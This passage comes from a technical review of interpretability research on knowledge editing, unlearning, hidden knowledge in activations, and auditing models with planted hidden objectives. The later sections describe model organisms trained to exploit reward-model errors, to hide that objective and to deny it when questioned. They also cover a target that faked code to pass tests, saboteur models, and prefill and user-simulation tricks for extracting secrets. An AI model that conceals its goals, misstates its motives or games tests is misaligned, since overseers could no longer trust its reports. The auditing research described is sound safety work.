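In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) agree that causal tracing is a poor guide for editing but think a better way of locating facts can help. Tracing measures effects on the output, so it tends to favour the components that turn a fact into an answer. Guo and colleagues looked instead for the layers that first add the fact to the subject's representation. They trained probes to predict each athlete's sport and chose the MLPs where the probes' accuracy rose fastest. They then fine-tuned only those MLPs to assign the athletes a different sport.

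On multiple-choice questions, these edits produced the new answer over 40 percentage points more often than edits placed by other methods. The researchers also retrained the models on the true sports of half the edited athletes and tested them on the other half. The models recovered up to 63% of the supposedly forgotten information when causal tracing had placed the edits, compared with about 20% for the researchers' method. The advantage was much smaller when the researchers edited every athlete in one sport. The relearning test could not distinguish the methods on CounterFact, because retraining did not undo any method's edits there.

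A more direct test requires knowing where a fact is stored. *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) trained models on invented people's email addresses, phone numbers and other details. To control where these were stored, it let the data about each group of people change only its own randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights. Existing methods for removing knowledge stopped the models from giving these details, but they mostly changed the wrong weights, and attacks could recover the information. When given the true location, even a simple gradient method erased the information and resisted the attacks.

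Location therefore seems to matter more for removing information than for overriding it. Hase and colleagues found that tracing didn't help with erasure either, but they judged erasure by the model's answers, which can change while the information remains. It's also uncertain how far the LACUNA result applies to ordinary models, whose facts may not be stored in such well-defined places. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) finds that the same removal methods do less harm to other knowledge in models whose representations overlap less, so some facts may be hard to remove without damaging others, even when their location is known exactly.

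### How well edited facts hold up in use

The high success rates for editing depended partly on lenient tests. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used six editing methods to correct wrong answers from Llama-2-7b-chat. The methods averaged about 96% on the usual tests but 38.5% in realistic question answering. Two of them did especially badly, while ROME scored 58.5%.

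One reason is teacher forcing, where the test supplies the earlier words of the correct answer at each step. If the answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", the model only has to produce "Röntgen" after "Wilhelm Conrad", even if it would have begun with another name. For ROME, the tests created a bigger problem by cutting off the output at the length of the correct answer. When Llama-3-8b instead generated text until it produced its own stopping point, ROME's score on bare questions fell from 95.4% to 47.8%. Edited models tended to repeat the answer endlessly or continue with something false, such as "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd".

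An edited model can also give the new answer where it shouldn't. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, edited models to change the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English. The models then also completed "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". All nine editing methods failed this kind of test on all four datasets. Even inserting the statement that her mother tongue is *not* English made the models answer "English". The edits had apparently linked her name to "English" largely regardless of the words between them. *But is it really in Rome?* similarly reports that after an edit moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome, mentioning the tower made the model more likely to talk about Rome than it had been to talk about Paris.

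Edits also often fail to update related facts that should change. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) explains the standard test with the musician Prince, who founded Paisley Park Records. If an edit gives him a new sibling, the model should also change its answers about the profession of Prince's sibling and about who the sibling of the label's founder is. *SUIT* (2025) reports results for 100 edits with AlphaEdit, a successor to ROME designed to protect existing knowledge. The edits always carried over to other names for the same subject. Questions like the one about the sibling's profession were answered correctly 48% of the time, but questions like the one about the label's founder were never answered correctly.

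*CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) reports that an edit can also alter facts that seem unrelated to the edited one but have similar internal representations, and that tests limited to other facts about the same subject often miss these changes.

Damage also accumulates over repeated edits. Yang and colleagues found that after 1,000 edits made one at a time, ROME's success rate was about 0.1% in all three models they tested. Later editing methods can also damage a model. In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence* (2026), three of five combinations of model and method fell to chance on MMLU, a general knowledge test, after 1,000 edits. One of them was AlphaEdit on a Qwen model. The edits themselves still scored 100%, so checking only those would not have revealed the damage.

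The collapse may be fixable. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) finds that repeated edits gradually disrupt the directions that a weight matrix amplifies most, which support the model's general abilities. Protecting those directions preserved much more of the models' abilities in tests of up to 20,000 edits.

### Fine-tuning and prompting

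The simplest alternative is to put the fact in the prompt. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) compared this with AlphaEdit and with fine-tuning on synthetic documents. The researchers inserted 24 false facts of varying plausibility into Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, such as that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. To fine-tune the model on each fact, they had a language model write 40,000 articles, textbook passages and other documents consistent with it, then mixed in an equal number of ordinary web pages.

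They then checked whether the model used the fact without a reminder, for example when it wrote code for a smart oven or estimated a bakery's maintenance budget. They also challenged the model by telling it that its training had included something false or by having another model argue against it.

AlphaEdit did poorly on both kinds of test. Prompting worked well for the indirect tasks, but the model often abandoned the fact when challenged. Fine-tuning on documents usually passed both, except with blatant falsehoods such as gravity following an inverse cube law. The comparison is somewhat unfair to AlphaEdit, which inserts single statements, so the researchers had to break a detailed story into many separate edits. The model's tendency to abandon a prompted fact should also matter less when the fact is true. For correcting a few wrong answers, a prompt takes little work, is easy to undo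 and leaves the weights unchanged, but someone has to supply it every time.

Yang and colleagues found that fine-tuning did slightly better than ROME on single corrections in Llama-2 (61.1% against 58.5%) but worse in Llama-3 (56.0% against 69.1%). After 1,000 sequential corrections, fine-tuning still succeeded 40.5% of the time on average, far more often than ROME, but it had badly damaged the models' answers to unrelated questions. The type of training data probably matters a great deal. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) taught models new facts through stories and questions that required several steps of reasoning, and found no loss on MMLU.

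### Repairing a fault where it was found

These results show that a component can take part in a fault without being the best place to repair it. Causal tracing is evidence that the middle MLPs take part, because restoring their activations brings the right answer back. To find the best place for a repair, a developer has to try it at several places and compare the results, including the side effects. The trace may suggest where to start, but for individual facts in GPT-J it did not help even with that.

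A successful repair is also weak evidence for the diagnosis behind it unless it works better than equally carefully tuned repairs elsewhere in the model. The repairs in *RESCUE*, which studied recurring errors in school mathematics, passed a control of this kind. The edits to race and gender directions in hiring models had no such control, so their success is weaker evidence of where the bias came from than the experiment with college names is.

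How much the location matters also depends on the purpose of the repair. Overriding an outdated answer from another layer may be good enough. But if the aim is to remove private data or dangerous knowledge, an override leaves the information in the weights, where someone else could recover it. The developer then needs to test the repair by rephrasing the questions and by retraining the model on related facts, because the model's ordinary answers will look the same whether the information was removed or only overridden.

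## Answers a model holds internally but does not give

Hidden knowledge is information that researchers can read from a model's activations but that the model does not express in its answers. An edited model may still hold a fact that it no longer gives as an answer, and unedited models can have hidden knowledge too. This matters for diagnosis because a wrong answer can mean either that the model never learned the fact or that it learned the fact but failed to produce it. Teaching the model the fact is an obvious repair for the first fault but may not fix the second.

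### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

A single answer is poor evidence of what a model knows, since it can change with the wording of the question or from one attempt to the next. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, therefore defined knowledge as the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. For a question $q$ with a set $A$ of right answers and a set $B$ of plausible wrong ones, a scoring function $S$ gives every answer a number, and

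$$K(q; S) = \frac{1}{|A|\,|B|}\sum_{a \in A}\sum_{b \in B} \mathbb{1}\left[S(q,a) > S(q,b)\right]$$

The bracket equals 1 when the right answer scores higher and 0 otherwise, so $K$ is the share of pairs that the score orders correctly. An external score may use only the probabilities of the model's output tokens, while an internal score may also use its activations. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal score gives a significantly higher average $K$ than every external score does.

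Their internal score came from a linear probe that read the model's activations after it had processed a question together with a candidate answer. They compared this score with three external ones: the probability of the model generating the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability of the model responding "True" when asked whether the answer was correct.

One of the questions was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58. These are the scores for Gemma-2-9B, excluding the length-adjusted score.

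| Candidate | Right? | Probability of generating it | Probability of "True" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |

Two right answers and four wrong ones make eight pairs, and $K$ is the fraction of pairs in which the right answer scores higher. By generation probability, "Volvo" scores higher than three wrong answers and "Volvo Buses" higher than none, so $K$ is 3/8. With the "True" question, "Volvo Buses" scores higher than three and ties with "BMW Group", and "Volvo" scores higher than two, so $K$ is 5/8. The probe orders all eight pairs correctly, so $K$ is 1. Its scores are all below one half, so it would reject both right answers if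 used as a yes-or-no classifier, but $K$ depends only on the order.

The full study tested Gemma, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. The probe beat the best external score for every model and every type of question. Its $K$ was 40% higher on average, but the gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. The best external score always came from the "True" question, so these models were better at checking answers than at producing them.

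The definition requires the internal score to beat every possible external score, but the researchers tested only three. None of the three was trained, while the probe was trained on labelled answers to 2,000 other questions. A trained external score might narrow the gap.

### Known answers that never came up

Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 candidate answers to each question. For 56% of the questions, every candidate was wrong. The researchers then added the true answer by hand, and in 9% of questions the probe ranked it above every wrong candidate, even though the model had never produced it in the samples. The share was 7.2% under a stricter count, which also required that no other wording of the right answer had appeared and that the true answer had a probability below 1%.

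A probe that had only learned to recognise likely answers could not have done this, because it would have ranked an answer that never came up in 1,000 attempts near the bottom. Its training examples would have made it more likely to confuse likely answers with right ones, since the right answers were the model's own first choices and the wrong ones were sampled at a high temperature, which makes unlikely answers more common.

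Using the probe to choose answers raised accuracy only slightly. The models' ordinary answers were right 21.2% of the time. Picking the most probable of the 1,000 samples raised this to 22.3%, and picking the one the probe scored highest raised it to 23.7%. The probe's choice would have been right 32.0% of the time if the true answer had always been among the candidates. A perfect choice among the 1,000 samples alone would have been right 44.3% of the time, so failing to recognise right answers that were sampled reduced accuracy more than failing to sample them. The researchers suggest that the model may have guessed some of the sampled right answers without knowing them.

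### Verdicts lost at the last step

Some apparently hidden knowledge is already visible in the output probabilities. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half of them did, and the model answered "YES" every time, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. But a probe on its activations separated valid from invalid conclusions with a score of 0.96 (as before, 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect).

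The researchers then looked at the margin, the difference between the model's output scores for "YES" and "NO". Without any probe, the margin separated the two groups with a score of 0.89. The model answers "YES" whenever the margin is above zero, which it was in every case. Suppose two valid conclusions have margins of 4.1 and 3.4, and two invalid ones have 2.6 and 1.9. The model accepts all four, but with a threshold of 3 it would get all four right. Villuri and colleagues fitted a threshold of 2.93, which raised accuracy to 81% on kinds of argument they had not used for fitting. Four worked examples in the prompt did just as well, mainly by centring the margins on zero.

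Comparing how well the margin and the probe rank the cases shows what kind of fault a model has. If the margin ranks them well, the answer is present in the output, and a new threshold or a better prompt can recover it. If only the probe ranks them well, recovering the answer requires access to the activations. If neither does, there may be no answer to recover. The probe's advantage over the margin was 0.076 in Qwen3-0.6B and about 0.01 in the 4B and 8B versions.

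$K$ compares answers to the same question, and adding a constant to every score doesn't change their order. A badly placed threshold therefore can't explain the results for Gemma, Llama and Mistral, though it could explain many weaker claims based only on comparing a probe with the answers a model gives.

A model can also fail to use information in the prompt. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) wrote prompts that set KEY1 to "apple" and KEY2 to "banana", with long stretches of filler after each, and then asked for KEY1. Small models gave the wrong word more often as the filler got longer. When Qwen2.5-3B gave the wrong word with 256 tokens of filler, a linear probe on its last layer still recovered the right one 74% of the time. Guessing among all the words in the experiment would give about 2%, but only two appear in such a prompt, so 50% is a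 fairer comparison.

With 1,024 tokens of filler, repeating the right pairing closer to the question raised the number of correct answers from 0 to 399 out of 400. This remedy doesn't require access to activations, but whoever writes the prompt has to know which pairing the question will ask about.

### Familiar names and the default refusal

Sometimes a model has an internal signal that it does not know the answer, but answers anyway. Claude 3.5 Haiku, an earlier Anthropic model, declines to answer by default. Its "can't answer" features turn on whenever a user asks the assistant something, and features for familiar names turn them off. The model answers "Basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but when asked about Michael Batkin, it says that it cannot find such a person.

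A model can give a false answer when the name is familiar but the requested fact is not. When a user asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a famous paper that he did not write. Several familiar-name features were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline to answer. Activating them on the question about Batkin made it name a seemingly random sport. These interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity, so the features are probably only part of the mechanism.

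Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had earlier found similar features in Google's Gemma 2 models. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and called a name known if the model got at least two facts about it right and unknown if it got all of them wrong. For each sparse autoencoder latent, they took the difference between the shares of known and unknown names that activated it. To find latents that worked for all four categories, they ranked each one by its worst category. The top-ranked latent for unknown names activated on "Michael Joordan" and the film "20 Angry Men", but not on the correct names.

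Steering experiments tested whether these latents affect what the model does. Adding the unknown-name direction made Gemma 2 2B decline almost all of 100 questions about unknown names, as well as a question about a famous basketball player. Removing that direction from the weights made refusals much rarer. Adding the known-name direction reduced refusals only slightly overall, but in one example it led the model to invent facts about a nonexistent player, Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in the 9B model.

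The unknown-name direction also interferes with recall. Later attention heads normally attend to a name to extract facts about it, but they did so less after the researchers added the direction, even for well-known names. The model may therefore decline to answer partly because it has retrieved less information about the name.

Turning up the unknown-name latent replaces some invented answers with refusals, but it isn't a repair, because it also blocks answers that the model would have got right. A better signal would track the requested fact instead of the name. Ferrando and colleagues found a latent in a smaller Gemma chat model that predicted whether an answer would be right before the model began to give it, but with a score of only 0.73.

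### Errors that the written reasoning does not show

A model can sound almost as confident in a wrong written solution to a mathematics problem as in a right one. Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained linear probes to predict from the activations whether a written solution reached the wrong answer. On 200 new problems, the probe for Qwen2.5-3B scored 0.95, compared with 0.82 for checking whether five separate attempts agreed and 0.67 for the model's stated confidence. On a five-point scale, that confidence averaged 4.87 for right solutions and 4.55 for wrong ones.

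The 0.95 comes from complete solutions. To compare the activations with the text, the researchers used only the first step of each solution, where the probe scored 0.79 and a classifier based on word frequencies scored 0.59. The 0.79 comes from just 89 solutions, with a confidence interval from 0.63 to 0.84. Probe scores on new problems also varied across five models, from 0.72 to 0.96.

The probe's score may partly reflect how difficult the problem is. To check this, Yuan and colleagues compared several solutions to the same problem. In Qwen2.5-3B, the average score was 0.48 for wrong solutions and 0.28 for right ones, so the score also depends on the solution itself. But the difference was small in the 14B model (0.50 against 0.45) and not significant in a model trained specifically for reasoning.

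They then tried to use the signal to correct the errors. In one test, they took problems that a model solved only some of the time and changed its activations while it wrote a new solution. The table gives the share of correct answers.

| Change to the activations | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 33% |
| Replaced with activations from a correct solution | 35% | 33% |
| Blended with them, 30% correct | 52% | 20% |
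| Blended with them, half and half | 0% | 7% |
| Error direction subtracted | 65% | 47% |

Other attempts also failed. Steering away from the error direction on a wider set of problems raised accuracy by at most 4 percentage points, and at high strength it lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 6 points. Using the probe to choose among 12 solutions gave Qwen2.5-3B an accuracy of 62%, while a majority vote gave 75%. At least one of the 12 was right for 88% of the problems, so better selection could have beaten both methods. This is surprisingly poor for a probe that scored 0.95, and it suggests that the probe is much better at telling hard problems from easy ones than at comparing solutions to the same problem.

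Yuan and colleagues conclude that the signal is diagnostic rather than causal. A solution can go wrong because the model misread the question, chose an unsuitable method or dropped a minus sign. A single direction may mark all three errors, but removing it doesn't correct them. Editing a fact is easier in this respect because the editor supplies the new answer.

The explanation is plausible, but the patching results support it less than they seem to. An activation from a correct solution also carries the numbers and wording of that solution, which may not fit what the model has written so far. An equal blend of the two activations may not correspond to any real text. Either problem could ruin the output even if the error signal did play a causal role. Subtracting only the error direction is a cleaner test. It left the smaller model unchanged but raised the larger one from 33% to 47%. Changing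 the signal clearly doesn't correct errors reliably, but it remains open whether the signal has any causal effect.

### Finding the step where reasoning failed

A probe would be more useful if it could identify the step that ruined a solution. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, tested this on 4B and 8B versions of Qwen3. They restarted the model from many points in each wrong solution and counted how often it still reached the right answer. They took the failure to occur at the first point from which the success rate stays at or below 10%.

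Suppose a model is restarted eight times from each of six successive points in a solution, and succeeds 5, 3, 0, 2, 0 and 0 times. The failure is at the fifth point, because no restart succeeds from there on. The third point doesn't count, since the model could still recover at the fourth. In some wrong solutions the success rate never drops permanently, so another attempt might well succeed. In others the rate is 10% or less from the start, and the problem is probably too hard for the model.

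The results were largely negative. Failures tend to come late, at a median of 70% of the way through a solution for the 4B model and 75% for the 8B model, so always guessing a fixed fraction of the length is a strong baseline. At 4B, a probe trained to find the failing step did not beat this baseline in any of ten runs, though averaging several probes beat it under one of two training schemes. At 8B, the only kind of probe tested did worse than the baseline in all five runs. The labels are noisy and come from few restarts, so the activations may hold more information about the failing step than these probes recovered.

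Subhnil and colleagues' probe scored 0.81 at detecting whether a solution was wrong at all, against 0.78 and 0.77 for a classifier that used only the text. This lead of 0.03 to 0.04 is far smaller than the 0.20 that Yuan and colleagues reported. The two studies used different models, problems and text classifiers. Subhnil and colleagues gave theirs the whole solution and features such as how often the model backtracked, whereas Yuan and colleagues' classifier used word frequencies in a first step, which are easy to beat.

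The probe was also weakest on solutions with an identifiable failing step, where locating the step would help most. At 8B, it rated 81% of these solutions as more likely right than wrong, compared with 47% of wrong solutions that another attempt could have fixed.

### What the probe may have learned instead

The main objection to all these results is that a probe is itself a trained model. It may have learned the answers from its own training data, or learned a cue that correlates with correct answers on one task but not on the next.

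Researchers can rule out the first possibility by keeping training and test facts apart. Gekhman and colleagues removed any question that appeared in both sets. For questions about spouses, they also removed people who were the subject of a training question and the answer to a test question, because the answer to "Who is A married to?" reveals the answer to "Who is B married to?" Villuri and colleagues went further and tested each probe on a logical structure absent from its training data.

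Cues in the candidate answer are harder to exclude. Villuri and colleagues trained a second probe on activations from prompts without the premises, so it could rely only on how plausible a conclusion sounded. It still scored 0.82, compared with 0.96 for the original probe. When the false conclusions were made by adding a negation, the second probe scored 0.93. But when they used the same words with the roles swapped, it scored only 0.59 while the original scored 0.92, so in that case the original probe was detecting something that depended on the premises.

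They also designed a task with no such cues. The prompt describes an ant's moves on a grid and proposes a final position, and every wrong position is the right one for some other path. A probe that saw only the proposed position scored exactly 0.50. With the moves included, the probe on Qwen3-0.6B scored 0.70 for paths of two or three moves, and the margin scored 0.59. For longer paths, which the model could not follow, the probe scored 0.58 and the margin 0.54. The probe's low score on the longer paths makes its higher score on the short ones more credible.

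When a model writes its own answers, visible features of the text often indicate whether they are right. Small models, for example, tend to fail by writing fragments. In one such test with a 4B model, ten visible features, including length and format, predicted correctness with a score of 0.95, while the probe scored 0.82. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a probe chose among four finished answers and picked a right one in 27 of 32 cases. A selector using only surface features picked a right one in 24, and chance would give about 21. With so few cases, the difference between 27 and 24 could easily be luck.

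Even a probe that passes these tests may not work on other tasks. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) describes earlier work in which linear probes predicted better than chance whether a model would answer trivia questions correctly, but did less well on mathematics. Training also affects what a probe detects. Subhnil and colleagues trained two probes on the same layers, with different labels and other design choices. One probe usually gave higher scores to wrong solutions with a failing step than to wrong solutions that another attempt could fix, and the other usually did the opposite. Developers should therefore test a probe on the task and the kind of failure it is meant to catch.

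### Models trained to keep a secret

In most of these studies, researchers cannot be certain what information the model holds. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* by training secrets into models. One kind of model gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never says it. Another follows instructions written in Base64, a code that turns text into strings of letters and digits, but refuses to reveal those instructions. The third gives advice suited to a user of one gender while denying that it knows the user's gender.

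A smaller language model, the auditor, had to guess the secret from a single exchange plus the output of one tool. Some tools read the activations. The logit lens, for example, shows which words the model would predict if a middle layer were its last, and another tool listed the most informative sparse autoencoder latents. On ordinary requests, these tools usually helped the auditor. They gave no help when applied to the original models, before the secret training, except on Base64, some of which the original model could already decode. The signal therefore came from the secret, not from the wording of the requests.

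Asking the models for their secrets directly usually failed because the researchers had trained them to resist. Other methods that use only text did better than the internal tools. The most effective was to start the model's reply with words such as "My secret is:" and let the model continue. Another was to have the model write the user's next message, where its training in secrecy seemed to affect it less. Both methods revealed the encoded instruction and the user's gender more than 90% of the time. The internal tools also helped with these two secrets, but less. Almost nothing worked for the secret word, although starting the model's reply worked better when the prompt also asked for the word in another language.

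Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, so the activations may contain no trace of the secret. Any method that reads activations therefore requires the model to be using the information when the researcher looks. The auditor also saw only one exchange, and a longer conversation might have revealed the secrets without any special method.

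In an earlier draft of the study, the internal tools looked unrealistically effective at finding the secret word. The researchers had trained the word and gender models on little besides their secrets, which biased the activations towards the secret even when it was irrelevant. For the final version, they mixed in ten times as many unrelated conversations. Any test on a planted fault, including the planted objective in the next section, can overstate what internal methods would find in an ordinary model.

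## Finding an objective that researchers had hidden in a model

An objective is harder to uncover than a single fact, such as a secret word or a user's gender, because it can show up as dozens of habits that seem unrelated. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained such an objective into a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku and asked four teams of people, who did not know what it was, to find it. As Anthropic describes in *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the model put chocolate into every recipe, asked for tips and broke coding conventions, and an auditor succeeded by naming the one motive behind all these habits. Three of the four teams did so.

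### Training the objective in

Developers often train chat models with scores from a reward model, a second model trained to imitate human ratings. The imitation is imperfect, so a chat model can raise its score with answers that people don't prefer, and flattering the user is a familiar result. The objective that researchers hid in the model was to exploit such errors wherever possible.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the training on Llama 3.3 70B in the same three stages. A model organism is a model that researchers have deliberately given a fault so they can study it. In the first stage, they trained the model on the original game's invented documents, which described 52 errors that reward models supposedly make and credited a fictional Oxford study with discovering them. The supposed errors included preferring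 recipes with chocolate, Python variables named in the wrong style, and health advice that doesn't suggest seeing a doctor.

In the second stage, the researchers trained the model to exploit the errors. They sampled six answers to each prompt, four of them with instructions to maximise the reward model's score, and counted the errors that each answer exploited. For example, an onion soup recipe with chocolate and "2.0 onions" would exploit two errors, and a normal recipe none. They then trained the model to prefer the two answers that exploited the most errors to the two that exploited the fewest, using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of one answer relative to another. The original had used ordinary fine-tuning and reinforcement learning at this stage.

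To check that the model had learned more than a list of habits, the researchers left five errors out of the second stage, along with every conversation where they judged that one of the five could apply. The model still exploited these five more often after that stage, which shows that it could act on errors it had only read about in the documents. In a stricter test, they put a new preference in a news article and attributed it either to reward models or to someone else, such as a mathematician. During training, the original Haiku model's tendency to favour preferences attributed to reward models over those attributed to others grew by 11 percentage points. In the Llama version, the difference was small and could have been due to chance. The evidence for a general objective of pleasing reward models is therefore stronger for Haiku than for Llama.

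One of the 52 errors was that reward models supposedly give very low scores to answers that admit to flaws in training, so the model's objective included keeping that objective secret. In the third stage, Claude wrote conversations designed to extract a confession, and the researchers trained the model to prefer answers that didn't reveal the objective. Before this stage, when a user asked the model why it had expressed the efficiency of photosynthesis as both 3.5% and odds of 1:28, it blamed errors in reward models and cited the Oxford study. Afterwards, it replied that it simply found the format helpful. Confessions fell to almost zero, even when the questioner already knew about the objective.

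### From an odd answer to the documents

One successful approach in the original game was to inspect the active latents of a sparse autoencoder that the researchers had trained on data including the invented documents. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues took a similar approach with an ordinary autoencoder for Llama.

The investigation started with odd answers. When asked about its hidden goal, the model denied having one and added that July has 31.0 days. The researchers recorded the latents at the token that opens the assistant's turn, where the model has read the question but not begun to answer. They added up each latent's strength over all the prompts in their training set and examined the 20 with the highest totals.

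Next, they looked at where in the answers those latents were active. One was active when the model gave a country's population in parentheses, used needless decimal places, recommended a film or encouraged the user to vote. These habits share no topic or wording, so a latent that is active for all of them suggests a common cause.

The last step is to find other text that activates the same latent. The latent was also active on passages in the invented documents that mentioned the Oxford study or described the errors. An auditor who read those documents would find the objective explained in plain English.

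The researchers already knew the answer when they ran this demonstration, and they are unsure whether finding the latent would have helped a real auditing team. In the original Llama model, the latent responds mainly to chemistry and other technical text, though also to machine learning, so an automatic label could easily mislead auditors. The researchers also did not ablate the latent, so it may mark the habits without causing them, like the "keys" latent in the introduction. That would matter for repairing the model, but an audit only needs the latent to lead to the documents.

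### Searching the data and questioning the model

An auditor can also search the training data directly. Semantic search finds texts by meaning instead of exact wording, so someone who had noticed the model adding chocolate to recipes could search for recipes and reward models and might find the same documents without an autoencoder. But they would first have to notice a habit and think of a useful query.

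Questioning the model reveals its hidden objective only if the questions get around the training that taught it to conceal that objective. One method, which also revealed some of the secrets in the previous section, is to have the model write the user's next message. Another is to have it continue a text that describes an assistant with strange habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, and stops just before explaining their cause. With the model from the original game, the first method revealed something about reward model errors in 1.2% of samples and the second in 11.4%.

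Even a low rate of revealing answers can be enough, because an auditor can easily draw many samples. If the samples are independent, the chance of getting at least one revealing answer in 20 is 21% for the first method and 91% ($1 - 0.886^{20}$) for the second. But in the Llama replication, both methods almost always failed. How well an interview works depends on how far the concealment training generalises, which an auditor can't know in advance.

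### Automated auditors

People can play the game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* replaced them with language models that could chat with the target, search its training data and use interpretability tools. A single agent found the objective 13% of the time. It often fixated on an early hypothesis, so the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. They found that both the interpretability tools and semantic search were key to finding the objective. They had also developed the agent on this game, so it may do worse on a new one.

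A useful audit must also clear models that have no planted fault. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested this with a person working alongside an auditing agent. The pair identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. The saboteurs had not been trained in concealment, so this test was easier than finding the hidden objective.

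### Asking questions about activations

An autoencoder gives an auditor a list of latents to interpret. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, such as "What is the assistant's goal?" Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made one by fine-tuning a copy of the model under study. The oracle's prompt contains a question and some placeholder tokens. At each placeholder, the researchers add an activation $v$ from the target model to the oracle's own early activation $h$:

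$$h' = h + \|h\|\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

If $h$ is (3, 4), which has length 5, and $v$ is (0, 2), then $h'$ is (3, 9). Changing $v$ to (0, 200) would give the same result, so the oracle receives the activation's direction but not its length.

The oracles were trained on about a million examples. Some were questions about the instructions a model had been given, some were yes-or-no questions about a text, and the rest required the oracle to predict the words before or after the activations. None came from a model with a planted fault, but the oracles still did better than earlier internal tools on the secret-keeping models described in the previous section. On the secret word, they were right only 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool.

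Oracles often guess wrongly and do not indicate when they are unsure. They are also hard to evaluate because, as *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out, an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activation and answer from that, in which case an auditor could give the text to an ordinary language model instead. To test this, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues trained models on facts about invented people, then gave the oracles the activations from prompts that contained only a name. Oracles for three open models correctly answered about 14% of questions such as "What is this person's favourite food?", compared with 5% without oracle training. The one for Claude 3.5 Haiku reached 35%. The oracles were therefore extracting information that was not in the text, but not reliably.

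### Which tools help an auditor

A single planted objective is a narrow basis for comparing tools. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 faulty versions of Llama 3.3 70B using 14 planted behaviours, including flattery, a secret preference for Russia's interests and scepticism towards AI regulation. They trained each version on either example conversations or documents about its behaviour, then applied a weaker or stronger form of concealment training. Before the concealment training, the document-trained models confessed on about 51% of test prompts and the conversation-trained ones on about 9%, according to the researchers' summary of the work.

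The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, which could always chat with the target and usually had one extra tool. It made ten guesses at the end and succeeded if any was right, which is a generous standard. The table shows results across all 56 models.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with prompts written by a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
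| Starting the target's reply, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three methods without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated testing tool | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools need no access to activations. On document-trained models with the weaker concealment training, the five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger concealment training, they lowered it by about 3.5 points. Among the internal tools, activation oracles and steering the model towards confessing did best, while autoencoders and the logit lens helped little on any type of model. This may be partly because these auditors had no training data to search, so they could not follow a latent to an explanatory document.

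Autoencoders did help in some cases. With one model sceptical of AI regulation, the auditor succeeded in 1 of 16 attempts by chatting alone and in 8 of 16 when autoencoder latents for AI governance and criticism of government guided its questions. But it succeeded in 14 of 16 with activation oracles and in 15 of 16 with two of the methods that use a helper model.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues also found that a tool could produce good evidence on its own without making the auditor more successful. The auditor never used text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. Steering towards honesty often made the target admit to faults it did not have, so the auditor followed false leads. Sometimes the auditor had the right evidence but drew no conclusion from it. For example, one target faked solutions to programming problems by writing code that only passed the tests. Latents for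 the format of competitive programming problems were active, but the auditor kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. A more capable auditor might make better use of the same tools, so the low scores partly reflect Haiku 4.5's ability as an auditor.

### How the planting changes the result

The training method affected auditors' success about as much as the choice of tool. Averaged over all the tools, auditors succeeded on 51.3% of attempts with the easiest type of model, which was trained on documents and had weaker concealment, and on 22.2% with the hardest, which was trained on conversations and had stronger concealment.

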